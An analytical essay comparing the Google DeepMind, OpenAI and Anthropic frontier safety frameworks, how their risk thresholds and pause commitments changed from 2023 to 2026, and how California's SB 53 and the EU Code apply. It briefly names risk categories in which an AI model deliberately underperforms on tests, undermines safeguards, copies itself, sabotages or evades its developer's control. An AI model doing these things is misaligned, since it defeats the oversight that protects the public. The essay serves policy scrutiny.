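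DeepMind lists what it will consider: how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted such harm and how bad the results were, and what other publicly available models can do. A reviewer who ignored the results of safeguard tests would depart from the framework. But DeepMind sets no limit, whereas the UK's nuclear regulator has a numerical threshold for unacceptable risk. DeepMind also gives the considerations no weights, so two reviewers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to release the model.

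Google DeepMind writes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. It also writes that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". DeepMind is candid about the subjectivity, since nobody can make these assessments precisely, but this means it cannot expect several evaluators with the same evidence to reach the same verdict.

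### An imagined model at the cyber level

Suppose DeepMind trains a model that can break into the control systems of a typical electricity company in a few hours, a job that would take a skilled team weeks. Under the framework, people at DeepMind would have to use their discretion at eight points.

1. **Whether to run the full tests.** A new model gets them before its first external release, except that DeepMind may skip them for a small release to trusted testers if it judges the risk acceptable. If the model is an update, staff first decide whether it has improved enough to need them.
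2. **Whether the results trigger an alert.** Say the model completes six of ten simulated break-ins. DeepMind sets its own "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a CCL, and the framework does not say where they lie. If the model crosses one but staff judge it still distant from the CCL and its risks acceptable, they may respond by moving the alert threshold.
3. **Whether the model has reached the CCL.** It must provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". "Uplift" means extra help to an attacker. DeepMind does not define "sufficient", "high impact" or "severe".
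4. **How well to guard the weights.** DeepMind recommends a level of security designed to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals. It may accept less if it judges the existing security adequate, for instance because it matches the security of similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.
5. **Whether the safeguards are good enough.** Say hired testers need 60 hours on average to get around them. Nothing in the framework indicates whether 60 hours is enough.
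6. **How much allowance to make for rivals.** If another company has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk.
7. **Whether to approve the release.** The decision belongs to "the appropriate governance function", which DeepMind doesn't identify. Its section on governance is one paragraph long and promises legal, compliance and safety reviews.
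8. **Whether to tell the government.** DeepMind "aims" to share information if it assesses that a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

The safeguards in the fifth item apply only to external release. DeepMind may keep developing the model and using it internally without them, because it thinks background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by its own staff.

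The cyber level also blurs the distinction between a capability threshold and a risk threshold, because it defines an ability by the harm expected from it. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity instead describes tasks, such as automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. Deciding what counts as "reasonably hardened" also takes judgement, but a tester can build such a target and see whether the model breaks in.

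The allowance for rivals has a particularly large effect because DeepMind uses different baselines at different steps. It measures the "additional" harm in a CCL against a world without generative AI, but when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, it may compare the model with others already on the market. For example, the yearly chance of a severe cyberattack might be 1 percent without generative AI, 4 percent once a rival has released a poorly guarded model, and 4.2 percent if DeepMind releases its own as well. DeepMind's model would then add only 0.2 percentage points, so its marginal risk would be low. If DeepMind had released first, the same model might have added about 3 points. DeepMind's model could therefore go from unacceptable to acceptable after a rival's release, without any change to the model or its safeguards, even though the risk to the public had quadrupled.

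An outsider could show a breach if DeepMind released a new frontier model to the public without ever testing it against the levels, or released one at a CCL without a safety case, though DeepMind does not promise to publish its safety cases. It would be much harder to show that DeepMind had released a model with an unacceptable risk, because the test is whether DeepMind judged the risk acceptable. Readers can easily miss how much is left to DeepMind's discretion. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter summary, says the company "commits to a higher security standard for misuse risks", but DeepMind only recommends that standard and allows itself the exceptions in the fourth item.

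### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI starts by choosing which dangers to track. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a danger must meet five criteria:

- It is plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- It is measurable: tests exist, or researchers can build them, for abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- It is severe, on a definition that OpenAI supplies.
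- It is "net new": nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can prevent it once it is under way.

Three areas qualify, namely biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

OpenAI requires the dangers it tracks to be measurable and puts those it can't yet measure well on a separate list, which makes its thresholds look better than the science behind them. This list of "research categories" includes a model's ability to underperform on tests deliberately and to undermine the safeguards around it. It also includes nuclear weapons, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. That is a good reason not to invent a test, and OpenAI does attach some consequences to the list. For example, if a model seems to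 be underperforming deliberately, testers must overcome the underperformance or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities. But a reader who looks only at the three tracked areas could mistake a gap in the science for a sign that the danger is small.

OpenAI's thresholds are High, for models that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI will not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk, and it applies the same condition to a Critical model during development. Minimizing a risk normally means making it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" weakens this to small enough, and OpenAI doesn't state how small that is.

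OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the document, promised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. Staff must list the plausible ways the harm could occur, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure each safeguard and what result it must achieve. They then write a Safeguards Report, which includes an assessment of the residual risk. A critic argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version was clearer than the old one but that its sections on safeguards generally don't specify the level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The targets for individual safeguards partly answer this objection, since staff can fail to meet a target once they have written it down. But staff choose the targets case by case, and OpenAI may summarise or redact what it publishes about them, so outsiders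 may never see what result a safeguard had to achieve.

OpenAI is much clearer than DeepMind about who decides. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence for each release that the framework covers and recommends what to do. The company's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". Leadership also appoints the group's chair, appoints its members to one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". A board committee oversees this process, and the board may reverse a decision.

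The advantage of this arrangement is that one identifiable person is responsible for accepting the risk. Its weakness is that the advisers depend on the person they advise, and leadership can overrule them without breaking the framework. OpenAI described the process more loosely in November 2026, writing that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The wording may be looser because that statement also covered research and internal use.

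The firmest rule in the three documents is that OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An outsider who learned that OpenAI had classed a model as Critical and kept training it without such a standard would have clear evidence of a breach. However, OpenAI decides whether a model is Critical, using "holistic judgment" as well as test scores, and it can end the halt by writing the standard. The rule also doesn't specify what happens when OpenAI is unsure. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that a coming model was Critical.

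### Anthropic's "strong argument"

The central table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has three columns: dangerous abilities or uses, what Anthropic plans to do about each, and what it recommends for the whole industry. One row covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, the industry recommendation is that a frontier developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights.

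Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. In the column for its own plans, it promises to keep protections at least as robust as its present ones, which include programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests and rewards for people who find ways around them. It also expects to meet the industry standard for this danger, but does not guarantee it. For the most advanced systems in the table, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

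Anthropic explains the split as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its influence. Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause for this reason. The columns make promises easier to distinguish from aspirations than they are in the other two frameworks.

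Anthropic used to list specific controls for future models, but found the lists "overly rigid" and now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument, and it thinks third parties should ultimately judge which arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic makes that judgement itself. Every three to six months, its experts draft a Risk Report on its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may then develop or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. The trust can demand an external review of a report, and it approves the choice of reviewers.

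Anthropic promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a close competitor has poor safeguards, the situation Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for. It could still pause in that case, and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

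An outsider could tell if Anthropic broke its procedures, for example if it published no Risk Report for seven months or showed the unredacted version to fewer than 200 employees. About once a year, Anthropic will pay a third party to check for such violations, but that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and nobody outside the company is responsible for ruling on whether its arguments are too weak.

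Some of Anthropic's plans are easier to check than the phrase, even though the company calls them public goals and not hard commitments. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 to be able, by 1 January 2027, to find holes in its own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It declared success on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the reward programmes it had run on its biological safeguards between April and September. Anthropic graded its own work, but it had set the date and the comparison beforehand, so it could have failed publicly.

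### Allowances for what rivals do

All three companies may take less care, or accept more risk, when a rival's release makes their own marginal risk low. A company that held back might mainly send customers to the developer with weaker safeguards. But every company can reason the same way about the others, so standards may fall everywhere.

OpenAI attaches the most conditions. It may lower its requirements only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. If every company followed this last rule, standards could fall only to just above those of the least careful developer, whereas they could fall to that developer's level if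 every company matched the others, as DeepMind may do for security. However, OpenAI's advisers also weigh other developers' safeguards as an ordinary factor when judging whether OpenAI's own are sufficient, and none of these conditions applies to that judgment.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk others already pose. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because of what rivals are doing, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. DeepMind has no comparable requirement to tell the public that a rival's model affected its decision.

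The companies also define "extra" ability differently. DeepMind compares a model with a world without generative AI, OpenAI mostly with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic, in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, with the best AI models of 2023. These baselines have the advantage of being fixed. If each new model were compared with whatever was already on the market, models could become steadily more dangerous without any one of them seeming much worse than its predecessor.

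### Whether 500 deaths are a catastrophe

Suppose an AI system plays a central part in an event that kills 500 people. The documents differ on whether this is the kind of harm a framework exists to prevent. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, has the most exact definition.

| Definition | What it covers | An event with 500 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "severe harm" | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Too small, unless injuries or economic damage bring it over the line |
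| SB 53: "catastrophic risk" | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds | Large enough |
| Anthropic: "catastrophic risk" | The most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Probably too small |
| Google DeepMind: "severe" harm | No figure | Unclear; it might be only "significant" |

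Five hundred deaths is ten times California's figure of 50 but at most a quarter of OpenAI's "thousands", which must mean at least 2,000. Anthropic writes that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" rather than any statutory definition. Many people would call 500 deaths in one attack a catastrophe, but Anthropic's examples suggest it means something far larger.

Under SB 53, the harm must be large enough, and the model must have materially contributed to it by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. If a model shut down hospitals on its own initiative and 500 patients died, the event would qualify, but it might not if human hackers had directed the model at every step.

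OpenAI deliberately sets a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it has other safety measures for smaller harms. The gap may also matter less in practice than the difference in figures implies, because a safeguard that stops a novice from making a weapon that could kill thousands would often also stop them from making one that could kill 500. Even so, readers who know only the everyday meanings of the terms would probably not expect that a company could sincerely report no risk of "severe harm" from a model that posed a "catastrophic risk" under Californian law.

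### Which words the law backs

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they review safeguards before release. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of the previous year's revenue for any developer these duties cover, so bad publicity may deter more than the fine.

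The act sets no acceptable level of risk. It turns a company's own statements into duties, and more definite statements create stronger duties. The state can enforce a promise to test every new model before release, but a promise to release a model only when the company considers the risk acceptable requires little more than considering the risk.

It is also unclear how far the duty applies to the best-known documents, because companies have begun to write separate ones for regulators. OpenAI (2026) announced such a document in May to explain how its practices fit California's act and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) a voluntary framework.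 Separate documents let a company keep its own policy more ambitious than the law, as OpenAI says it intends, but the state might then have power to enforce only the compliance document and not the policy that the public debates.

SB 53's rule on misleading statements is broader because it applies wherever a statement appears. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The rule exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. It could affect how companies advertise their frameworks. Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* describes protocols that "ensure" the company's most advanced models remain reliable and aligned with human values, whereas the framework itself only "aims to address" severe risks. A court might well treat "ensure" as ordinary promotional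 language. The state would have a much easier case against a company that claimed its safety advisers had approved a release when they had opposed it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail on how a company should reach its verdict. Signing is voluntary, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. A signatory can use the Code to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act, which allows the Commission to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

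For each of the main dangers, the Code's capability-based risk tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, justify that method, and leave a safety margin. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge each individual risk and the overall risk acceptable. The Code does not define "acceptable" either, so each company chooses its own criteria and must defend them to a regulator.

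DeepMind's wording follows the Code closely in places. Its "risk acceptance determination" resembles the Code's "systemic risk acceptance determination", and its four risk areas nearly match those the Code singles out, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The timing is also consistent with influence from the Code, since Google DeepMind (2025) announced "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. That influence is only an inference, because DeepMind never names the Code in the framework. Some of the shared vocabulary may also have passed from company frameworks to the Code, since Williams and Freund describe those frameworks as a foundation for European and American regulation.

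DeepMind's framework matches the Code less closely on the Code's most demanding requirements. Its alert thresholds provide something like a safety margin, but in its five steps DeepMind judges each capability level separately and does not judge the overall risk. The Code also requires measurable tiers, and it is doubtful whether "sufficient uplift" for harm "at severe scale" is measurable when DeepMind has put no number on either phrase.

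## How the same words changed meaning between 2023 and 2026

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred the company from releasing any model that still rated "high" after safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT‑6 Astra, which the company rated Critical for cybersecurity, the top of its scale. Between the two documents, OpenAI changed its ratings to measure what a model can do without safeguards, instead of the danger that remains once they are in place. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their vocabulary too, so anyone comparing a 2023 promise with a 2026 announcement has to check whether the words still mean the same thing.

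### A test for revisions

A company may rewrite a threshold because it has learned something, or because it wants to avoid being constrained by the old one. Readers can judge which is more likely by checking whether the company made the change before or after one of its models approached the threshold, whether it announced the change, and whether it has ever tightened rules as well as loosened them.

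The answers are evidence but not proof. Testers often learn most about a threshold when a model approaches it, because their tests then stop giving clear results, so a change made at that point may be honest. A company can also announce openly that it is weakening a rule, or tighten one without having to change what it does. It can even tighten and loosen a threshold at once. If it lowers the level of ability that counts as dangerous, models reach the threshold sooner, but it can also commit to doing less when they do.

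### OpenAI stops rating risk and starts rating ability

OpenAI (2023) graded each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers were to score each model twice, first without safeguards, in versions tuned for misuse, and then with them. The score with safeguards determined whether OpenAI could release the model or develop it further. The April 2025 version kept the words "high" and "critical" but changed their meanings.

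| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the levels rate | Risk, before and after safeguards | Ability, before safeguards |
| Release | Only at "medium" or below after safeguards | Allowed at High once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Further development | Only at "high" or below after safeguards | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
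| Critical in cybersecurity | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects", or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | The same, except that the flaws need only be "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Critical in biology | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or helps anyone create a known one, or completes the whole process itself when connected to equipment | The same, without "helps anyone create a known one" |

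Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, although it had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". This makes the change sound larger than it was, because the old limit applied to a model's risk after safeguards, while the new label describes its risk before them. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI could release a model that scored high without safeguards if the safeguards brought it down to medium. Both versions allow the release of a dangerous model with good enough safeguards, but they differ on what counts as good enough.

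In 2023, testers were supposed to check whether safeguards had reduced the risk enough by rerunning the same tests on the safeguarded model. OpenAI called this approach "flawed" in its 2025 change log but didn't say why. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a test of pathogen knowledge even if a patient attacker could get around the refusals, unless the testers find the same way around them. The newer method is better because staff set a target for each safeguard and test it separately. But "sufficiently minimize" has no written definition, unlike "medium", which for biological weapons meant that the model gave meaningful extra help to people who were already experts.

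OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* called the two remaining levels "streamlined". In the change log, OpenAI explained that low and medium "were not operationally involved" in its work, although medium had been the limit for release. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the lower levels had helped people think about how dangerous a model was, on a scale that ran in effect from zero to four. With only two levels left, a harmless model and a model just short of High both go unrated.

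OpenAI made these changes when it expected its models to reach the threshold soon. In April 2025 it wrote that it was "on the cusp" of models that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and it later recalled that by June its models were approaching High in biology. It announced the new meaning of the levels and listed its reasons. It is harder to say whether OpenAI loosened the rule, because it replaced a poor method with a better one but no longer defined the standard.

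### Critical moves closer in cybersecurity and further away in biology

OpenAI lowered the level of cybersecurity ability that counts as Critical. Under the 2023 definition, a model could qualify by breaking all software or by carrying out a novel attack from a general goal. No tester could show that a model can break all software, so in practice a model could qualify only by the second route. OpenAI kept that route but changed the first to breaking "many" well-protected systems. The new wording doesn't specify how many that is, but a tester can at least pick some of these systems and see whether the model gets in. OpenAI made the change sixteen months before it first reported that it could not rule out Critical in one of its models, and the change made that finding more likely. A company trying to keep its models below the threshold would be unlikely to do this. However, OpenAI left the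 change out of its log, and next to the new definition it still justified the threshold by the danger of exploits "for all software".

OpenAI raised its biological thresholds between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, it classed a model that let anyone create a known biological weapon as Critical because, it said, this would "maximally extend accessibility". Under the 2025 text, such a model is only High, so OpenAI may continue developing it and may release it with safeguards. OpenAI also dropped the part of the old High definition that covered models that let an expert develop any new biological threat, even a weak one. It had called a weak new threat a leading indicator of catastrophic ones.

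This is partly because the new general definitions reserve Critical for a qualitatively new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", and a known weapon has a precedent. The scheme is tidier, but someone with no training who can suddenly make a known pathogen is just as dangerous as before. OpenAI did not list this change in its log either, and this one made the threshold harder to reach while its models were getting better at biology.

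OpenAI also removed whole areas from the scale. In 2023 it had described a critically persuasive model as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". In 2025 it wrote that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and largely needed society-wide solutions, and it moved the subject to its usage rules and other policies. Mowshowitz was unconvinced, because a danger that requires a response from society may also require one from the company. A weapon for controlling nation-states would also seem capable of causing harm on the scale that OpenAI calls severe. Google DeepMind, by contrast, now counts harmful manipulation among its four main risk areas.

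OpenAI also demoted replication. In 2023, a model that could profitably survive and copy itself "in the wild" was Critical, and OpenAI could not have developed it further without safeguards that reduced the risk. In 2025, OpenAI moved this ability to its research list, saying its account of the danger was not yet mature enough. If a model has the ability, OpenAI plans to move replication back to the tracked list.

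Anthropic had made a similar change six months earlier. Outsiders could check its 2023 threshold for early signs of replication, and crossing it triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint". When a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic tests it further and speeds up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but no higher standard applies automatically. It is unclear how close Anthropic's models were to the old threshold, so the timing is weak evidence of its motive. Still, both companies loosened their response, and researchers who doubt that replication is dangerous on its own might think they were right to.

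OpenAI also narrowed its commitments on outside review and testing. In 2023 it promised that independent third parties would audit its tests and safeguards, and that it would test a model whenever the model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods) had more than doubled, including during training. In 2025 it promised outside testing only where it judged that a release warranted this and where it was "available and feasible". It also committed to testing before release, with a check during development only if its forecasts suggested severe risk. The change log, which covers only "key changes", includes the decision to deprioritize safety drills but neither of these changes. Other revisions made the framework stricter. OpenAI began to treat any single round of tests as a lower limit on what a model can do, and it added a requirement for safeguards against misaligned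 models in large-scale internal use once a model is High in cybersecurity.

### What "halt further development" requires

In 2023, OpenAI's rule on stopping specified the result that safeguards had to achieve. If OpenAI expected a model to reach "critical" risk before safeguards were applied, it committed to having enough safeguards ready by the time the model reached that level to bring the risk back down to "high". Work that made models safer could continue. OpenAI also wrote that it would need "dependable evidence" that the model would not begin critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

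Under the 2025 wording, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, although "halt further development" sounds stricter because it makes no exception for safety work. A separate clause requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so OpenAI must do more than list safeguards, but it no longer has to lower any rating. The framework also contained no standard for Critical. Its detailed examples of safeguards were all for High, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the responses to Critical were "not yet specified". OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical.

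OpenAI had not yet updated its framework when it announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It paused the work on the model that did not meet new security controls and let the rest continue. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated back to 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then said that safeguards for such a model must cover both people misusing it and the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised.

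In effect, OpenAI set its requirements for the Critical threshold openly, in a series of announcements, but only after it already had a model that needed them. The safeguards it describes are stricter than its earlier ones, but whether it has tightened the rule on halting depends on a revised framework it has not yet published.

### Google DeepMind adds a level below "critical"

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had only Critical Capability Levels, so every model was either at a critical level or below all of them. In April 2026, a year after OpenAI dropped its lower levels, Google DeepMind added lower levels called Tracked Capability Levels.

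"Critical" kept its definition, but "not critical" came to include both models at a tracked level and models below every level. Models at a tracked level no longer get the automatic pass that DeepMind gives to models below every level. DeepMind published this tightening. It also addresses Mowshowitz's complaint about OpenAI's scale, because outsiders can learn that a model has become somewhat dangerous before it becomes very dangerous. The value of the change depends on how DeepMind interprets "significant" harm, the trigger for a tracked level.

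### Three meanings of "AI Safety Level"

In 2023, Anthropic used AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to name both models and safeguards. An "ASL-3 model" had certain dangerous abilities, and "ASL-3 measures" were the safeguards Anthropic had to apply to such a model. From October 2024, "ASL" referred only to the safeguards, and Anthropic called the abilities "capability thresholds". Since February 2026, "ASL" has referred only to safeguards that Anthropic already has in place.

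After the 2024 change, a higher safety level meant stricter protection rather than a more dangerous model, which corrected a fault. There is no evidence that Anthropic gained anything from this except clarity. However, when Anthropic explained its 2026 revision, it described the original levels as sets of safeguards, as if the later meaning had applied from the start.

After the 2026 change, Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3, but no longer as part of a scale. For models that could help with new and far worse chemical and biological weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use, rather than the fourth level one might have expected. It recommends that the industry as a whole do more, but does not organize those recommendations into levels.

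In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained ASL-3 models. It had removed that promise from its policy by the time it brought the ASL-3 safeguards into force in May 2025. In February 2026, it still described the higher levels as "largely undefined". It explained that it had "hoped to develop them in more detail" once it knew more about the models, wording that does not indicate it had made a promise.

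Anthropic argued that nobody could specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. That is a fair point about a fifth or sixth level, but Anthropic had promised to stay one level ahead. The change does badly on every part of the test. Anthropic dropped the promise as its models were approaching the third level, omitted this from its main account of the revision, and set no comparable deadline in its place. Oliver Habryka worried in 2023 that the fourth level would never materialise, and he was largely right.

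A smaller revision, version 2.2, took effect on 14 May 2025. It removed sophisticated insiders from the list of potential thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic activated that standard the same month. The earlier wording may have been unrealistic, because insiders with legitimate access are very hard to stop, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion just before its deadline.

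### Anthropic gives up the implied pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to have the matching safeguards ready as models crossed each threshold, and implied that it would pause if it could not. Version 3.0 replaced that language with narrower promises to delay, which depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic explained its reasons by assessing the original policy against what it had hoped to achieve. It judged that the policy had led its own staff to build better safeguards, especially the programs that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly failed. Anthropic found preset levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, especially in biology, so it often could not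 say whether a model had crossed one. Governments moved slowly, and some of the safeguards planned for later levels looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, that called the strictest security standard "currently not possible".

Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. It deserves some credit for this, because it could have appeared to keep its word by keeping the old structure and quietly filling in weak requirements, which outsiders would have found harder to criticise than an open change.

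The reasons do not all support the same conclusion, though. Ambiguous test results are a reason to act earlier, and Anthropic did add safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic says the ambiguity mainly weakened its case for asking others to act. The case for giving up a promise about its own conduct rests on the collective-action argument rather than on ambiguity. According to that argument, a careful company that stops alone leaves AI development to careless ones.

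People already knew this argument in 2023, when METR made its exception for developers with more dangerous rivals and Siméon Campos attacked it as a "white knight clause". Anthropic also recalls knowing from the start that a single company might not be able to implement some later safeguards alone, and hoping that governments would be ready to help by then. Between 2023 and 2026, it mostly learned that this help was not coming, which makes a lone pause less useful. But a promise to stop is valuable mainly because it still holds when stopping becomes difficult, and competition was always the most likely cause of that difficulty.

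Mowshowitz read the revision as a broken promise. Others had certainly relied on the old wording. In 2023, Evan Hubinger defended these policies as pauses. That defence does not fit the revised policy, because a test result alone no longer requires a pause.

The footnote that Williams and Freund pointed out in their assessment for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, contains an escape clause, which means that Anthropic gave up less than the headlines suggested. Yet Anthropic described the old policy as a commitment to bring risk down to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". If Anthropic understood its promise that way, it broke the promise in 2026. If the footnote governed, most readers had believed for more than two years in a firmer promise than the one Anthropic had made. In that case, it is harder to accuse Anthropic of breaking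 faith but easier to criticise its wording as too reassuring.

Anthropic announced the change at length and tightened other rules in the same revision, which introduced Risk Reports and, in some circumstances, outside review of them. It stressed that it made the change before reaching the higher levels and before any rival had put it in the position it feared. Acting early would count in the company's favour for most revisions, but it is more ambiguous here because Anthropic removed a promise to stop before ever having to act on it. The evidence fits a company that did learn something but also lowered its commitment, even though it was open about doing so.

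### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic took thirteen months to replace the first version of its policy. After version 3.0, it issued four more versions in less than five months, the last on 8 July 2026. It rewrote the thresholds for both automated AI research and novel chemical and biological weapons.

In February, a model reached that threshold if it could "significantly help" a moderately well-funded team with expert support make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The July wording, which Anthropic explains in several footnotes, requires the model to be able to replace expertise that only a few hundred people in the world have, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish without recruiting any of them. But the weapon only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19.

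The new threshold therefore sets a lower bar for harm and a higher bar for ability. A model that helped a team a great deal but still left it needing a specialist might have crossed the February threshold and would not cross the July one. The July version is easier to test, though, because evaluators can ask specialists which steps require their expertise and then check whether the model can do those steps. Anthropic had already reported that it could no longer make a strong case that its models' biological risks were low, so its models were near at least the lower of its two biological thresholds when it made this change. The result of the test is mixed here, and much depends on how evaluators treat a model that can do most but not all of the specialist's work.

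Anthropic also changed a label while leaving the threshold almost unchanged. "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" became "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". Both labels cover AI systems with enough access and ability to carry out sabotage that would make a later catastrophe much more likely. The old label described an opportunity such a system would have, whereas the new one could suggest that Anthropic has already found the system to be misaligned. Someone who compared only the headings of the two versions would think the policy had changed more than it had.

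Anthropic says it will try not to change the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap "in a less ambitious direction simply because we are unable to achieve them", but this commitment does not cover the thresholds.

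## What systematic reviews of the frameworks found

Several groups of researchers have read many frameworks with a fixed method, to avoid judging a document by a single clause that may be its vaguest. They mostly read versions from 2025, so their results describe Anthropic's policy before it dropped the implied pause and Google DeepMind's framework before it added its lower levels.

### What twelve frameworks have in common

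METR did the simplest review, checking twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements in the December 2025 edition of its comparison. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way to update the framework. Eleven cover the security of the model's weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, although a threshold is of little use if testers underestimate the model.

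METR counted an element as present even if it was weak. For example, it lists cyberattacks among the dangers Anthropic covers, but Anthropic had written that the right threshold was "not clear at present". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026 without ever setting a threshold for it. METR also helped invent this kind of document, so it has some reason to want the frameworks to look successful. But it prints the relevant passages side by side, so readers can check them.

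Those passages show that companies often mean different things by the same element. For example, five of the thresholds for biological and similar weapons differ on how much help a model must give to meet them and on what that help is compared with.

| Company | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | "Significantly help" | Not stated |
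| OpenAI (High) | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools available in 2021 |
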